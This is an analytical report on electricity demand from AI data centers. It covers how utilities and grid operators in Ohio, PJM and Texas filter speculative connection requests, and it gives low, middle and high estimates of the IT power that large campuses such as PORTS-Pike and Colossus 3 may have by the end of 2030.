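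Chip supply offers another check on these requests. The world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of roughly 30 GW at the end of 2025, and the power needed for each year's new chips has been growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year. If total capacity grew at that rate, it would reach around 570 GW by the end of 2030. Data-center requests in Texas alone total about 427 GW, three quarters of that amount. The comparison is rough because some of those requests are for later years or for ordinary data centers, but many other places also have long queues.

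People in the power industry are skeptical too. Zach Miller, who handles data-center connections at the utility AEP Ohio, spoke of "tire kickers" in an interview for *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). Chris Taylor runs GridStor, a battery developer that sells to data centers and so has an interest in high forecasts. Even so, he said he would "take the under" on the bullish ones in S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), though he considers even the lowest estimates shockingly large. Neither man estimated how inflated the requests or forecasts are.

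### What happened when AEP Ohio asked for commitments

AEP Ohio's experience is the closest thing to a measurement of how much requested power is speculative. In March 2023, the utility stopped accepting new data-center connections for 28 months. By the end of that moratorium, 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW, about three times the utility's peak demand.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff (a set of prices and conditions) for new data centers of 25 MW or more. Under the main terms listed by the law firm Vorys, a customer must pay each month for up to 85% of its contracted capacity even if it uses less, compared with 65% before. Companies without strong credit and plenty of cash must post more collateral. The load may take up to four years to reach its full size, and the contract then runs for at least eight more. Customers that leave early pay an exit fee.

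These terms make duplicate requests expensive. In the example above, if the applicants signed contracts with all four utilities, they would have to pay for up to 2,550 MW that nobody used.

The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports how the pipeline shrank:

| Stage | Load | Share of original interest |
|---|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | 30,000 MW | 100% |
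| Willing to pay for an engineering study | About 13,000 MW | 43% |
| Signed a contract under the tariff | 5,642 MW | 19% |

AEP Ohio sees this as proof that the tariff filtered out speculative projects. But the 81% that disappeared probably includes some real projects. A developer with a tenant and financing may have gone to another state, built its own power plant or refused a 12-year commitment. The Buckeye Institute, which wants the state's supreme court to overturn the tariff, argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff treats promising customers as liabilities.

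The Ohio Manufacturers' Association doubts the 30 GW starting figure. Its president said that AEP had used the number in the media but never for planning, and had not lowered the forecast it gives PJM. Energy Central summarizes a further complaint that AEP's forecast was still at least 3.3 GW too high because it treated minimum payments as guaranteed demand. The manufacturers help pay for the grid, so they have an interest in lower forecasts, but they are right that a customer can pay for power without using it.

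The tariff also covers only part of the load under contract. Before the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio had signed data-center contracts for 12,219 MW, about two-thirds of the current total of almost 18 GW. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* exempts those customers for now. The company expects the full load to come online by 2035, so much of it may not be online by 2030.

### What each filter catches

Study fees remove the least serious applicants, but in Ohio, applicants never signed contracts for more than half of the load that remained after this step. Minimum payments work better because applicants owe more for each duplicate request, and the payments continue for years.

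To screen out speculative requests, AEP's Texas utility requires developers to prove that they have the financial capability and control the site, provide money for construction in advance, pay ERCOT's study fee, and disclose overlapping requests. Proof of site control is useful, but an option to buy a site costs far less than a campus, and one company can hold options on several sites.

PJM relies on its utilities' submissions for its forecast. In September 2026, it began reviewing submissions for the next forecast under stricter rules, which require utilities to ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere (PJM, 2026). State regulators can also comment. PJM's new template, described in *Inputs and Modeling* (Mooney, 2026), covers each project's owner, location, stage, permits and control of its site.

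Disclosure reveals only some duplicates. In the example, it would link the AI company's two requests and reduce the total from 4 to 3 GW. The land developers are separate customers with separate sites, so they could truthfully report no duplicates.

Even after all these checks, AEP Texas has 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, equal to 45% of the Texas grid's record demand. Many of these customers may be serious but still not get power on time. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Ascend Analytics that more than 80% of new large loads seeking a connection will lack matching generation by 2030.

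### How PJM discounts requests

PJM divides projects by how firmly the customer has committed. A project is "firm" if it has a binding agreement with the utility, such as an electric service obligation or a construction commitment. Only firm projects count in the forecast for PJM's capacity auction. Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, describes the other adjustments:

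- PJM assumes that a data center will use 70% of its requested capacity, unless the utility has evidence for another figure.
- It spreads each project's growth over at least 36 months.
- It generally counts non-firm projects as zero before 2030 and at 50% from then on.
- It reduces non-firm projects further if the total exceeds what national forecasts of data-center growth can support.

For the last step, PJM estimated that its region had about 40% of US data centers in 2025. On that basis, national forecasts supported growth of up to about 30 GW in the region by 2030. This is an indirect version of the comparison with chip supply, because PJM used analysts' market projections.

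The table applies these factors to a 1 GW campus that opens at the start of 2029, and shows how much of the 1 GW would be in the forecast at the end of 2030, assuming linear growth over the 36 months.

| Step | Firm project | Non-firm project |
|---|---|---|
| Requested capacity | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| After 70% utilization | 700 MW | 700 MW |
| After two years of a three-year ramp | 467 MW | 467 MW |
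| After the 50% discount | 467 MW | 233 MW |
| After national limits | 467 MW | 233 MW or less |

PJM made an exception for AEP, accepting its total for non-firm projects because AEP had already cut its customers' requests by more than half. AEP told PJM that take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay whether or not they use the power, backed 77% of its projects through 2030 (AEP, 2025).

Stricter vetting had a modest effect on PJM's overall forecast. In January 2026, PJM lowered its expected peak for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, according to Utility Dive. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) also cites lower projections for electric vehicles and the economy as reasons for the cut. But PJM raised its forecast for later years. It now expects peak demand to grow 3.6% a year over the next decade, up from 3.1%, and to reach about 222 GW in 2036.

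### How ERCOT discounts requests

ERCOT's forecasts show a much larger gap. For its 2025 forecast, ERCOT used historical data to reduce the utilities' projections and predicted about 60 GW of additional demand by 2031 (RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025)). Its unadjusted 2026 forecast was 278 GW for 2029 and 368 GW for 2032. ERCOT warned state regulators against using those figures for planning.

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two corrections. One would apply a *realization rate*, the share of computing loads due to start by March 2026 that had started. The other would use the results of Batch Zero, ERCOT's group study of large loads. In June 2026, the state commission chose the second and told ERCOT to use only the most mature projects, those classed as "base load".

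This replaces a percentage with a yes-or-no test. Of 498 GW of requests, Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, counted 65 GW as likely base load and another 25 GW as undecided. The forecast would therefore include 13–18% of the requested power. Adding that 65–90 GW to the record demand of 91 GW gives 156–181 GW, less than half the unadjusted figure for 2032. This rough sum leaves out other growth in demand and may count some sites that are already running twice. In September 2026, Utility Dive reported an ERCOT long-term forecast of 154 GW for 2035.

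The test could overcount or undercount real demand. Some base-load projects will be late or smaller than planned, but ERCOT counts them in full. It counts none of the 114 GW of less mature projects in the same study, although some will surely go ahead. These figures are also preliminary. ERCOT issued conditional classifications on 3 September and gave developers three business days to dispute them, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

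### When forecasts are too low

Several forecasters found in 2026 that they had underestimated demand, so discounting power requests heavily may be less prudent than it looks. In June 2025, 451 Research, part of S&P Global, predicted that US data centers would need 58 GW from the grid by the end of that year. They actually needed about 64.4 GW, up 25% from a year earlier. In April 2026, 451 Research raised its forecast for 2030 from 117.1 to 183.2 GW.

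Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, also raised EPRI's range for data-center electricity use in 2030 by 60%. They now expect data centers to use 9–17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4–5% today. This is weaker evidence than the 451 Research result for 2025, because EPRI's scenarios are partly based on announced plans, which may be inflated in the same way as the queues.

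By this standard, planners' adjusted forecasts don't look especially high. Grid Strategies' *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads* finds that they include about 90 GW of data-center growth for 2025–2030. The revised 451 Research forecast implies 119 GW, though the two figures may measure demand slightly differently.

Lovins makes the best case for caution. He recalls that in 1999 the US coal industry said information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, and that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. He was right that many proposed data centers would never be built. His May 2025 argument that AI had barely affected electricity demand is less convincing now.

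A small change in a demand forecast can greatly change how much generation gets built. PJM planned to buy 6,800 MW of new capacity to cover its expected shortfall. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, it might need as little as 630 MW, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The difference of about 6,200 MW is less than 4% of PJM's expected peak in 2028, but it would shrink the purchase by more than 90%. If PJM buys the smaller amount and the earlier forecasts turn out to be closer to the truth, real campuses will compete for too little generation.

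Consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor worry more about overestimating demand. In November, they urged PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it removed data centers from the forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### How speculative requests delay a real campus

Suppose a local grid can supply another 2 GW without new lines. Two speculative projects of 1 GW each apply first, and a real 1 GW campus applies third. Because engineers count the first two as built, they conclude that the third needs a new transmission line. The campus's developer may have to pay for the line and wait years for it. If one of the first two projects then withdraws, the campus no longer needs the line, but engineers have to redo the study, which delays the campus further.

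Speculative requests sometimes benefit the campus that does get built. A utility may build a large line to serve several proposed projects, and if the others disappear, the remaining one can use the spare capacity. Other customers may then have to cover part of the line's cost.

The delay can be severe, as it was during Ohio's moratorium. Requests had overwhelmed AEP Ohio, and a developer that was ready to build in March 2023 had to wait until July 2025 just to enter the new process. The moratorium may be one reason Meta built gas plants for its Prometheus campus, which is also in central Ohio.

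ERCOT has received so many power requests in Texas that they now take up much of its planning work. ERCOT (2026) reports that the commission let it skip its 2026 regional transmission plan so that its engineers could work on Batch Zero. ERCOT had expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify for the study, but about 205 GW looked eligible by late July. Projects that are not base load must compete for yearly allocations from 2028 to 2032, so a serious developer may get less power in 2030 than it asked for. ERCOT expects to finish the resulting transmission plan in fall 2027, which leaves little more than three years to build any new lines before the end of 2030.

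### Why a regional discount does not fit the largest site

Removing duplicate requests can shrink a regional total without changing the size of its largest project. In the example at the start, the total falls from 4 GW to 1 GW, but the campus is still 1 GW. PJM's 70% utilization factor converts a site's capacity into expected demand without changing the capacity itself, so a campus that draws 700 MW of its 1,000 MW still counts as a 1,000 MW campus. The 36-month ramp is too slow for the leading AI sites, since Abilene took only 14 months to go from first power to 824 MW of IT power.

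A discount for the chance of failure is an average over many projects and doesn't give the size of any one of them. If ERCOT counts 13% of all requests, the developer of a proposed 10 GW campus may still build all of it, some of it or none.

The record depends on whether any one large project succeeds. Suppose ten developers each propose a 5 GW campus, and each has a 10% chance of finishing by the deadline. The expected total is 5 GW, so a regional planner would rightly discount the 50 GW of proposals by 90%. But if the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one 5 GW campus is finished is

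1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

The projects' chances of success are linked because they need the same turbines, transformers, chips and investors. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one would succeed would be only 10%. The true figure is between 10% and the figure for fully independent projects, but a regional discount doesn't provide enough information to calculate it.

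The largest projects may also be less likely to succeed than the average one. Dividing Vegas's preliminary totals by the number of requests gives the average size in each group:

| Status for Batch Zero, July 2026 | Requests | Total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Base or studied load, undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
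| Excluded, no model of behavior in grid disturbances | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

The most mature projects are about half the size of those still awaiting an allocation. This may be partly because developers have only recently begun to propose very large campuses, but it means the success rate of older, smaller projects could overstate the chances of a 5 GW site, especially one from a first-time developer.

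Yet a single contract can also make a cautious regional estimate too low. As of February 2026, AEP Ohio had signed agreements for 5.6 GW under its new tariff. AEP has since reported a contract for one 10.4 GW data center in Ohio, almost twice the total for all those projects.

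## Judging an announced gigawatt campus

A planner can discount a long list of power requests by a fixed percentage, but anyone estimating the size of one campus has to examine the project itself. The announced figure is usually for the finished campus, but the developer may have secured land, power and money for only a small part of it.

### A checklist for announcements

| Item | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
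|---|---|---|
| Kind of gigawatt | A lease or filing that specifies IT power | A round number that could mean anything |
| Land and zoning | The developer controls the site and has its land-use permit | An option to buy, or a hearing still to come |
| Power supply | A signed agreement, with lines and plants that exist or are under construction | A place in a queue, or power plants without an owner |
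| Permits | Final approvals for water, air and generation | Applications |
| Financing | Closed construction loans for particular buildings | A planned stock offering |
| Tenant | A signed lease with few ways out | A search for customers |
| Visible construction | Roofs and cooling units in satellite images | Cleared land, or a groundbreaking ceremony |
| Phase dates | Several dated stages, each with its own source of power | One completion date for the whole campus |

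Strength on one item does not make up for weakness on another, because a campus can run only as many chips as its scarcest input allows:

IT power at the deadline = min(power supply / PUE, capacity of finished buildings, capacity with installed chips)

A lease for 8 GW therefore adds nothing in 2030 if only 2 GW of supply has arrived.

The first question about an announced gigawatt is whether it refers to the whole site's power or only the power for IT equipment, because the two can differ widely. pv magazine USA's *SB Energy secures $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank* (2026) described a data center that OpenAI had ordered in Milam County, Texas, as a 1.2 GW site. Quartr, which summarizes company filings, lists the same site at 753 MW of IT power. Even a PUE (total power divided by IT power) of 1.4 would leave about 860 MW for computing, so either the plan has shrunk or the larger number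 includes something besides cooling and losses.

Announced spending is a poor check on announced power. SpaceX puts the cost of a 6 GW campus in Arizona at $50 billion, and OpenAI puts the cost of a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia at $30 billion. At EPRI's estimate of about $37 billion per gigawatt, those sums would fully equip only 1.35 GW and 0.8 GW. The companies have probably left out the chips, which are most of the cost, or counted only the early stages.

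### PORTS-Pike: what 10 GW consists of

In March 2026, the Trump administration announced that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would build a 10 GW campus at the former Portsmouth enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. A lease with OpenAI followed in August, for 8 GW of IT power according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). The exact figure is 8,024 MW, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Route 23, Ohio* (2026), an investment newsletter that works through the project's filings. Dividing 10 GW by 8,024 MW gives 1.25, a plausible PUE, so the 10 GW is facility power. AEP's contract for a single 10.4 GW data center in Ohio is probably for this campus too.

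SB Energy has enough land for the first buildings, but it is less clear where the rest would go. Its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for coordinated federal permitting, described a 10 GW complex on about 2,700 acres of private land. The company's application to Ohio's environmental agency covered just over 1,000 acres, and Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, reports that the company has since cut that area to less than 500 acres. At the density in the federal notice, 500 acres would hold under 2 GW. SB Energy told Forster that it still plans 10 GW and that the application does not cover the whole project.

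**Power supply.** OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, largely through AEP's existing equipment. Any more will require new gas plants and transmission lines. AEP has chosen a route for about 50 miles of 765 kV line between the Baku and Gavin substations, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). The state's Power Siting Board still has to approve it. By the planning values used earlier, one such line could carry 6.6 GW, but the campus would need another way to get power if that line failed.

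The gas plants are the weakest part of the plan. The campus is supposed to have 9.2 GW of them, at a cost of $33 billion, but SB Energy does not expect to own or operate them. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the planned owner is a joint vehicle of the US Department of Commerce and an entity of a Japanese state bank, and that SB Energy had no agreement with any government body on funding or building the plants. On 10 November, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment. SB Energy still says it has access to turbines that fit its schedule.

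Only one of the plants is far along in permitting. It would generate 1.77 GW, and the siting board has scheduled hearings for 10 December 2026 and 6 January 2027. Data Center Frontier reports that the developer plans to start construction in early 2027 and begin phased operation in the third quarter of 2028. By mid-November, nobody had formally applied to build a second plant, of 5 GW, or the gas pipeline.

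The federal permitting schedule aimed to complete key reviews of the data center by late December 2026. In September, the federal Permitting Council reported that an Army Corps of Engineers permit would come late because SB Energy had redrawn its plans to avoid a cultural site. Ohio's environmental agency found the company's water quality application incomplete in July. SB Energy can begin grading where it will not disturb streams or wetlands.

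**Financing.** Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion of credit support for the first 4.25 GW, with an option to back the other 3.75 GW. If OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying rent, Nvidia would cover the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the owner recovered from a new tenant or a sale. The guarantee makes it easier to borrow, but it takes effect only as each lease begins, so it does not pay for construction or protect lenders if SB Energy never finishes a building.

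SB Energy needs a lot of outside money. It had a net loss of $3.2 billion on revenue of $139 million in the first half of 2026, and it plans to raise $5–7 billion on the stock market, according to the Korean report *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (정, 2026). The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the offering may slip into 2027.

The evidence for a tenant is strong, since OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. However, OpenAI starts paying only when capacity is ready, and it can terminate the lease if SB Energy misses certain milestones.

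Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, satellite images from late October and early November show cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations. SB Energy told Forster in November that construction of the first 800 MW phase would start before the end of the year.

Financing may become easier to follow than construction. Pike County (2026) has published proposed terms under which SB Energy would pay $100 million when it closes construction financing for each of Buildings 1, 3 and 5. The county's plan allows for up to 17 buildings, at about 470 MW of IT power each. Most of the annual payments would be due only for buildings that operate. The county and SB Energy have not reached a final agreement.

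The developer's filings are more useful than its publicity. SB Energy promises "multi-gigawatts of data centers by 2027" on its *Digital Infrastructure* web page. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* profile, which draws on the stock-market filing, shows only 0.8 GW of IT power under construction, nearly all in Milam County. The company had no data center in operation.

### A straight line to 2030

OpenAI has given dates for the first 800 MW, in 2028, and for the end of the buildout, in 2032. If both milestones come at the end of the year, a straight line between them gives

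800 + (8,024 − 800) × 24/48 ≈ 4,400 MW

of IT power at the end of 2030. This is an interpolation, not a company forecast. It does agree with the developer's plan, since the Korean report has the first 4.25 GW starting up in stages between 2028 and 2030.

The campus would need about 5.5 GW of facility power by then, nearly twice the largest load of any earlier industrial site. It would have to add 150 MW of IT power a month in 2029 and 2030, twice the average rate at Colossus 2 since that site first had power. At 470 MW per building, SB Energy would have to complete a building about every three months.

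| Assumption | IT power at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| First 800 MW arrives in mid-2028, completion still at the end of 2032 | 4.8 GW |
| Straight line from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032 | 4.4 GW |
| Completion slips to the end of 2034 | 3.2 GW |
| First 800 MW arrives in mid-2028, then growth of 75 MW a month | 3.1 GW |
| First 800 MW arrives at the end of 2028, then growth of 75 MW a month | 2.6 GW |
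| Only the 1.77 GW gas plant adds to the existing supply | 1.7–2.2 GW |
| First phase takes 1.4 times as long as planned, then 75 MW a month | 1.9 GW |
| First phase arrives, but nothing after it | 0.8 GW |
| First phase takes 2.2 times as long as planned | 0 |

The supply row depends on whether the first 800 MW is IT or facility power, and on how much of the gas plant's capacity counts as dependable. PJM credits gas plants with 78% of their capacity. PJM could also supply more power from the wider grid once the 765 kV line is ready, though PJM is already short of generation.

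The overruns of 1.4 and 2.2 come from the three campuses that reached 1 GW in 2026. Those forecasts looked only two to eight months ahead, so even a short delay produced a large ratio. For a phase planned two years out, 2.2 is probably too high. An overrun of 1.4 is more plausible, and would put the first 800 MW in the autumn of 2029, leaving 14 months for growth.

A reasonable middle estimate for PORTS-Pike is therefore 1.9 GW. The low case of 0.5 GW assumes that SB Energy has only one building running. The high case of 3.1 GW requires an early first phase, power from beyond the first gas plant, and construction at the pace of Colossus 2 by a company that has yet to open a data center. The straight-line projection is higher still and would take exceptional luck to meet.

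### How unusual the largest projects are

SB Energy's inexperience is common among developers of very large campuses. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (July 2026) found that companies that had never built a data center had announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined 87 GW.

BloombergNEF also calculated a *developer scaling factor*, the size of a project divided by the size of the largest one its developer has delivered. The median for the 100 largest projects rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025, when half of them were at least 8.7 times as large as anything their developer had finished.

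PORTS-Pike has no scaling factor yet, because SB Energy has not delivered an earlier project to compare it with. If the company completes Milam County first, the factor will be 10.7 for the whole Ohio campus but only about 1.1 for the first phase. Milam is therefore a good early test of whether SB Energy can deliver 800 MW in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has a factor of about 3.6 relative to the earlier Fairwater Atlanta project.

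Experience seems to matter most before construction begins. BloombergNEF compared the four largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon) with everyone else:

| Stage | Four largest cloud companies | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 3.0 years | 5.7 years |
| Construction | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Total | 5.3 years | 8.4 years |

The construction times are BloombergNEF's totals minus its figures for the earlier stage. If SB Energy starts building in December 2026 and takes 2.7 years, it will finish its first phase around August 2029, close to the date implied by an overrun of 1.4. But the construction times are averages for projects of many sizes, and the best AI builders are far quicker. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 239 MW in under eight months.

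The grid also limits how quickly a campus can connect. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-center demand in one year. If PORTS-Pike grew at a steady rate, it alone would add about 2.3 GW of facility power a year, more than a fifth of that record. BloombergNEF calculates that without faster connections, developers would need to build 48 GW of on-site gas generation by 2035 to meet its forecast. Developers have announced 124 GW, but BloombergNEF could find target dates for only 56% of it.

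BloombergNEF still raised its forecast for US data-center capacity in 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW since December 2025. It also says that inexperience may not lead to cancellations. The main risk for a single very large site is delay, since a campus that reaches 8 GW in 2035 may do little to raise the record for one site's power in 2030.

### Colossus 3: a fast builder without a permit

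SpaceX wants to build its next AI campus near Willcox, in Cochise County, Arizona. Elon Musk named it Colossus 3 on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports a request for up to 6 GW. If the 6 GW is facility power, it would support 4.3 to 5 GW of IT power.

The county's Planning and Zoning Commission is due to vote on a land-use permit on 9 December. The planning staff recommend approval with 13 conditions (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). SpaceX would build in four stages. Before each stage, it would obtain letters from two local power cooperatives on how much power is available, and it could not connect the stage until they confirmed the supply. The permit would cover 747 acres, though SpaceX owns or is buying about 1,351. County staff could add land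 later without another vote.

Approval would therefore settle little beyond the question of land. State regulators must also approve the power agreements with the cooperatives. Davis (2026) reports in *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk* that Kris Mayes, Arizona's attorney general, says the campus would need close to 20% of the state's current generating capacity. SpaceX has offered to pay about $3.6 billion for power lines and substations, but this would not pay for power plants.

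It is also unclear what kind of generation would supply the site. Davis's *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says* reports that a utility executive expects mostly solar and wind power. But SpaceX will not commit to renewables in writing, according to the utility chief quoted in Davis's *Utility CEO*. Epoch AI estimated that, nationally, 200 GW of solar could power 40 GW of data centers. At that ratio, 6 GW would take 30 GW of solar, about as much as all of Arizona's power plants can generate today. Wind would reduce the amount of solar needed, but nobody is likely to build on that scale by 2030.

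SpaceX usually brings in gas turbines while it waits for grid power. The Phoenix radio station KJZZ reported that Colossus 3 would rely on them until the cooperative could supply the full 6 GW, though Voltgrid News found no confirmation from SpaceX. Turbines supplied power quickly at the company's two Memphis campuses, but this may be harder to repeat, because a Reuters investigation found that SpaceX lacked federal air permits for more than 50 turbines it had installed in Mississippi to power those campuses.

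A sensible high estimate for Colossus 3 is 2.8 GW of IT power by the end of 2030. This assumes that SpaceX breaks ground in January 2027 and matches Colossus 2's average of 59 MW a month since construction began. The middle estimate is 1.2 GW, which assumes a start one year later and New Carlisle's slower 32 MW a month. The low estimate is zero, because the project has neither a permit nor a power contract.

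SpaceX is planning another campus in Brownsville, Texas, at a cost of $24 billion. The company says the site will generate all its own electricity (Giella, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*). In its public case for the project, SpaceX cites cost and jobs but gives no power figure, so there is no good basis for an estimate.

### Sites already under construction

Three other large campuses, Fairwater Wisconsin, Stargate New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, are planned to be much smaller than PORTS-Pike but are much further along. Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico are the largest and third-largest sites in Epoch AI's projections for 2028. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have 1,632 MW of IT power that year.

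Fairwater Wisconsin has the strongest case. Its first 369 MW phase is already operating, and Microsoft, its owner, has built a similar campus near Atlanta. Even if the remaining work took 2.2 times as long as planned, Microsoft would finish in early 2030. The main uncertainty is the site's size. Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, gives a range of 1.6 to 3.2 GW.

The same margin gives about 1.25 to 2.5 GW for the New Mexico campus. Epoch AI's ranking gives only a year, 2028, for its completion. If the last buildings are due late in 2028 and run far behind schedule, they could be finished after the end of 2030. A low estimate of 1.1 GW allows for this.

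Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Hyperion could grow to 5 GW over several years, well above the 1.6 GW that Epoch AI projects for the end of 2028. If Meta finished the 1.6 GW on that schedule and then added 55 MW a month, the rate at Abilene, Hyperion would have 3 GW by the end of 2030. This report uses 3 GW as its high figure. The middle figure assumes no expansion beyond 1.6 GW before 2031.

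OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia is harder to judge. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the campus would have 3.2 GW. If that means facility power, it would support 2.3 to 2.7 GW of IT power. Without dates for each phase, an estimate has to assume when work begins. The low estimate for the deadline is zero. Construction from January 2028 at Abilene's average of 28 MW a month would produce 1 GW by then, and starting a year earlier at New Carlisle's pace would produce 1.5 GW.

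Some even larger proposals, such as Crusoe's 10 GW campus in Wyoming and Amazon's reported 7.6 GW gas project in West Texas, still lack the detail needed for a useful estimate. Neither has a date by which several gigawatts of chips would be running.

### Delays, cancellations and local opposition

The largest plans often change before they fail outright. The 5 GW Stargate campus, for example, went from a single site to a group of sites. PORTS-Pike has kept its 10 GW target, even though the land in its state application has shrunk by more than half since the summer and its federal permit has been delayed. A reader who followed only the headline number would have missed both changes.

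A developer can seek public investors before it has a tenant. Fermi America, a Texas developer co-founded by former energy secretary Rick Perry, filed to sell shares in September 2025 with no revenue and no customers, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). SB Energy has a customer, but it warns investors in its own filing that its projects may be late or never finished, and it lists growing opposition to data centers among the risks.

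In Arizona, Cochise County's staff counted more than 1,000 comments on Colossus 3 and called them "overwhelmingly opposed". Letters against the project fill 2,672 pages, compared with 216 for letters in favor. Mayes asked the commission to wait for state and federal reviews, and to issue no building permits until SpaceX had every approval. Her request would have delayed SpaceX far longer than the staff's 13 conditions.

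So far, the opponents have not changed the county's position. County staff listed public input among the county standards the project met, and they backed the permit despite the opposition (Davis (2026), in *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox*). The county's elected supervisors, who would hear any appeal, voted 3–0 on 1 December to tell Mayes that her letter deserved no more weight than one from a private citizen outside the county (De Leon (2026), in *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*). An appeal to them looks unlikely to stop the project, though a lawsuit or a state agency still could.

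Opponents in Texas have had more success. Cameron County's commission refused SpaceX a tax break for the Brownsville campus in November. SpaceX is now seeking a ten-year exemption from the city of Starbase, where two of the three commissioners work for the company. The city will vote on 9 December, the same day Cochise County votes. In Georgia, OpenAI has offered residents commitments to try to avoid the resistance other projects have met.

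Refusing a campus a tax break makes it more expensive, but refusing it a permit or power contract can stop it. Delay alone may also matter for 2030. For each month of delay, a campus that grows like Colossus 2 would draw about 75 MW less at the deadline, so a year of hearings and appeals would reduce its power by 900 MW.

### Estimates for the end of 2030

The low and high figures are judgments, chosen to leave roughly a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are included for comparison, with Epoch AI's margin applied to their planned size. "Under construction" means the full planned size of a site where building has begun, including some buildings that do not exist yet.

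| Campus | Announced or planned power | Under construction, IT power | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 10 GW facility, 8 GW IT | None, grading only | 0.5 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.1 GW |
| Colossus 3, Arizona | 6 GW | None | 0 | 1.2 GW | 2.8 GW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Up to 5 GW | 1.6 GW | 1.0 GW | 1.6 GW | 3.0 GW |
| OpenAI, Georgia | 3.2 GW | Unclear | 0 | 1.0 GW | 1.5 GW |
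| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.3 GW IT | 2.3 GW | 1.6 GW | 2.3 GW | 3.2 GW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1.9 GW IT | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 2.7 GW |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1.8 GW IT | 1.8 GW | 1.1 GW | 1.8 GW | 2.5 GW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.5 GW IT | 1.5 GW | 1.1 GW | 1.5 GW | 2.1 GW |

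## Sites in the Gulf and other places with ample power

All eight campuses in those estimates are in the United States. The most ambitious project elsewhere is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the AI company G42 plans 5 GW of computing capacity. The Gulf has experience powering large sites, since the aluminum smelters at Al Taweelah and in Bahrain each take about 2.5 GW. But no chips were running at the Abu Dhabi campus in mid-November 2026, and the war with Iran that began in February has probably ended the plan to put all 5 GW at one site.

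### What counts as ample power

A country that generates a lot of electricity may have none to spare, because most of its output already has customers. For a campus, ample power means spare firm capacity that can reach one site:

power available to a site = min(F − D − R, T)

Here F is the region's dependable generating capacity at the hour of highest demand, D is that demand, R is the reserve for breakdowns, and T is the power that lines and nearby plants can deliver to the site.

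Abu Dhabi started with very little spare generating capacity. EWEC, the state company that buys the emirate's power, had 18.95 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2022 and a peak demand of 16.39 GW, according to the energy newsletter MEES. The difference was about 16% of the peak, roughly what a grid needs as a reserve. EWEC's advantage is that it can move quickly. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) explains that EWEC forecasts demand, plans and buys capacity, and runs the system, so it can order a power plant for data centers without waiting for several other bodies to agree.

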